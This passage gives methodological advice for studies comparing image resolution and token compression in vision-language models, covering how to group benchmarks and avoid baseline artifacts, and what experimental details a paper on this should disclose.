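A contrast can average near zero over all benchmarks even when it is positive on some and negative on others. In the comparison by Khosla and colleagues, region tokens gained 1.9 points on depth estimation and 1.3 on segmentation, but lost 0.8 on questions about images. A five-condition study should therefore report each contrast separately for text-heavy benchmarks, such as DocVQA and TextVQA, and for whole-scene benchmarks, such as GQA. Counting and locating objects should form a third group, because they depend heavily on where the tokens fall.

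The experimenter should choose these groups before seeing the scores, because picking only the benchmarks where B beats A would make detail look more useful than it generally is.

Even within a benchmark, a model can answer many questions without fine image detail. Liao and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model answered them correctly from the shrunken image. With 75% of the tokens removed, the four compression methods averaged 50 to 54% on the questions the model had missed and 85 to 87% on those it had answered correctly.

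This sorting is useful, but it should use a different run of A from the one that serves as the baseline. If the same run does both, A scores zero by definition on the questions it got wrong, so C − A can't be negative on those questions, and some of the apparent gain will be lucky guesses.

### What to disclose

A reader can check a resolution claim only if the paper gives the following details.

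- The size of each image when loaded and when it enters the encoder, and the interpolation method for every resize, including both steps of the upsampled control.
- The patch size, the encoder grid and any interpolation of position codes.
- Whether the encoder processes the image whole or in tiles. Fang and colleagues found that tiling raised OCRBench by 3.6 to 5.5 points at a fixed token budget, so a tiled C and an untiled A would differ for this reason too.
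- The measured token count, with its mean and range.
- Any extra marker tokens. *MolmoAct*, for example, adds one between rows of the image, which also tells the language model where each row ends. Merged tokens have no rows to mark.
- The operator's position in the model, its window size or number of queries, and the number of connector weights in each condition.
- Which parts of the model the experimenter trained, for how many steps and on how many examples, and whether the operator was present during training.
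- The settings tried in each condition, including those that failed.
- The number of runs, what differed between them, and the spread of scores.
- The raw scores for all five conditions on every benchmark, so that readers can calculate contrasts the paper leaves out.
- The lengths, similarity and footprints of the tokens in C and E, measured as in the previous section.
- The software version and configuration file, since default token budgets can change.
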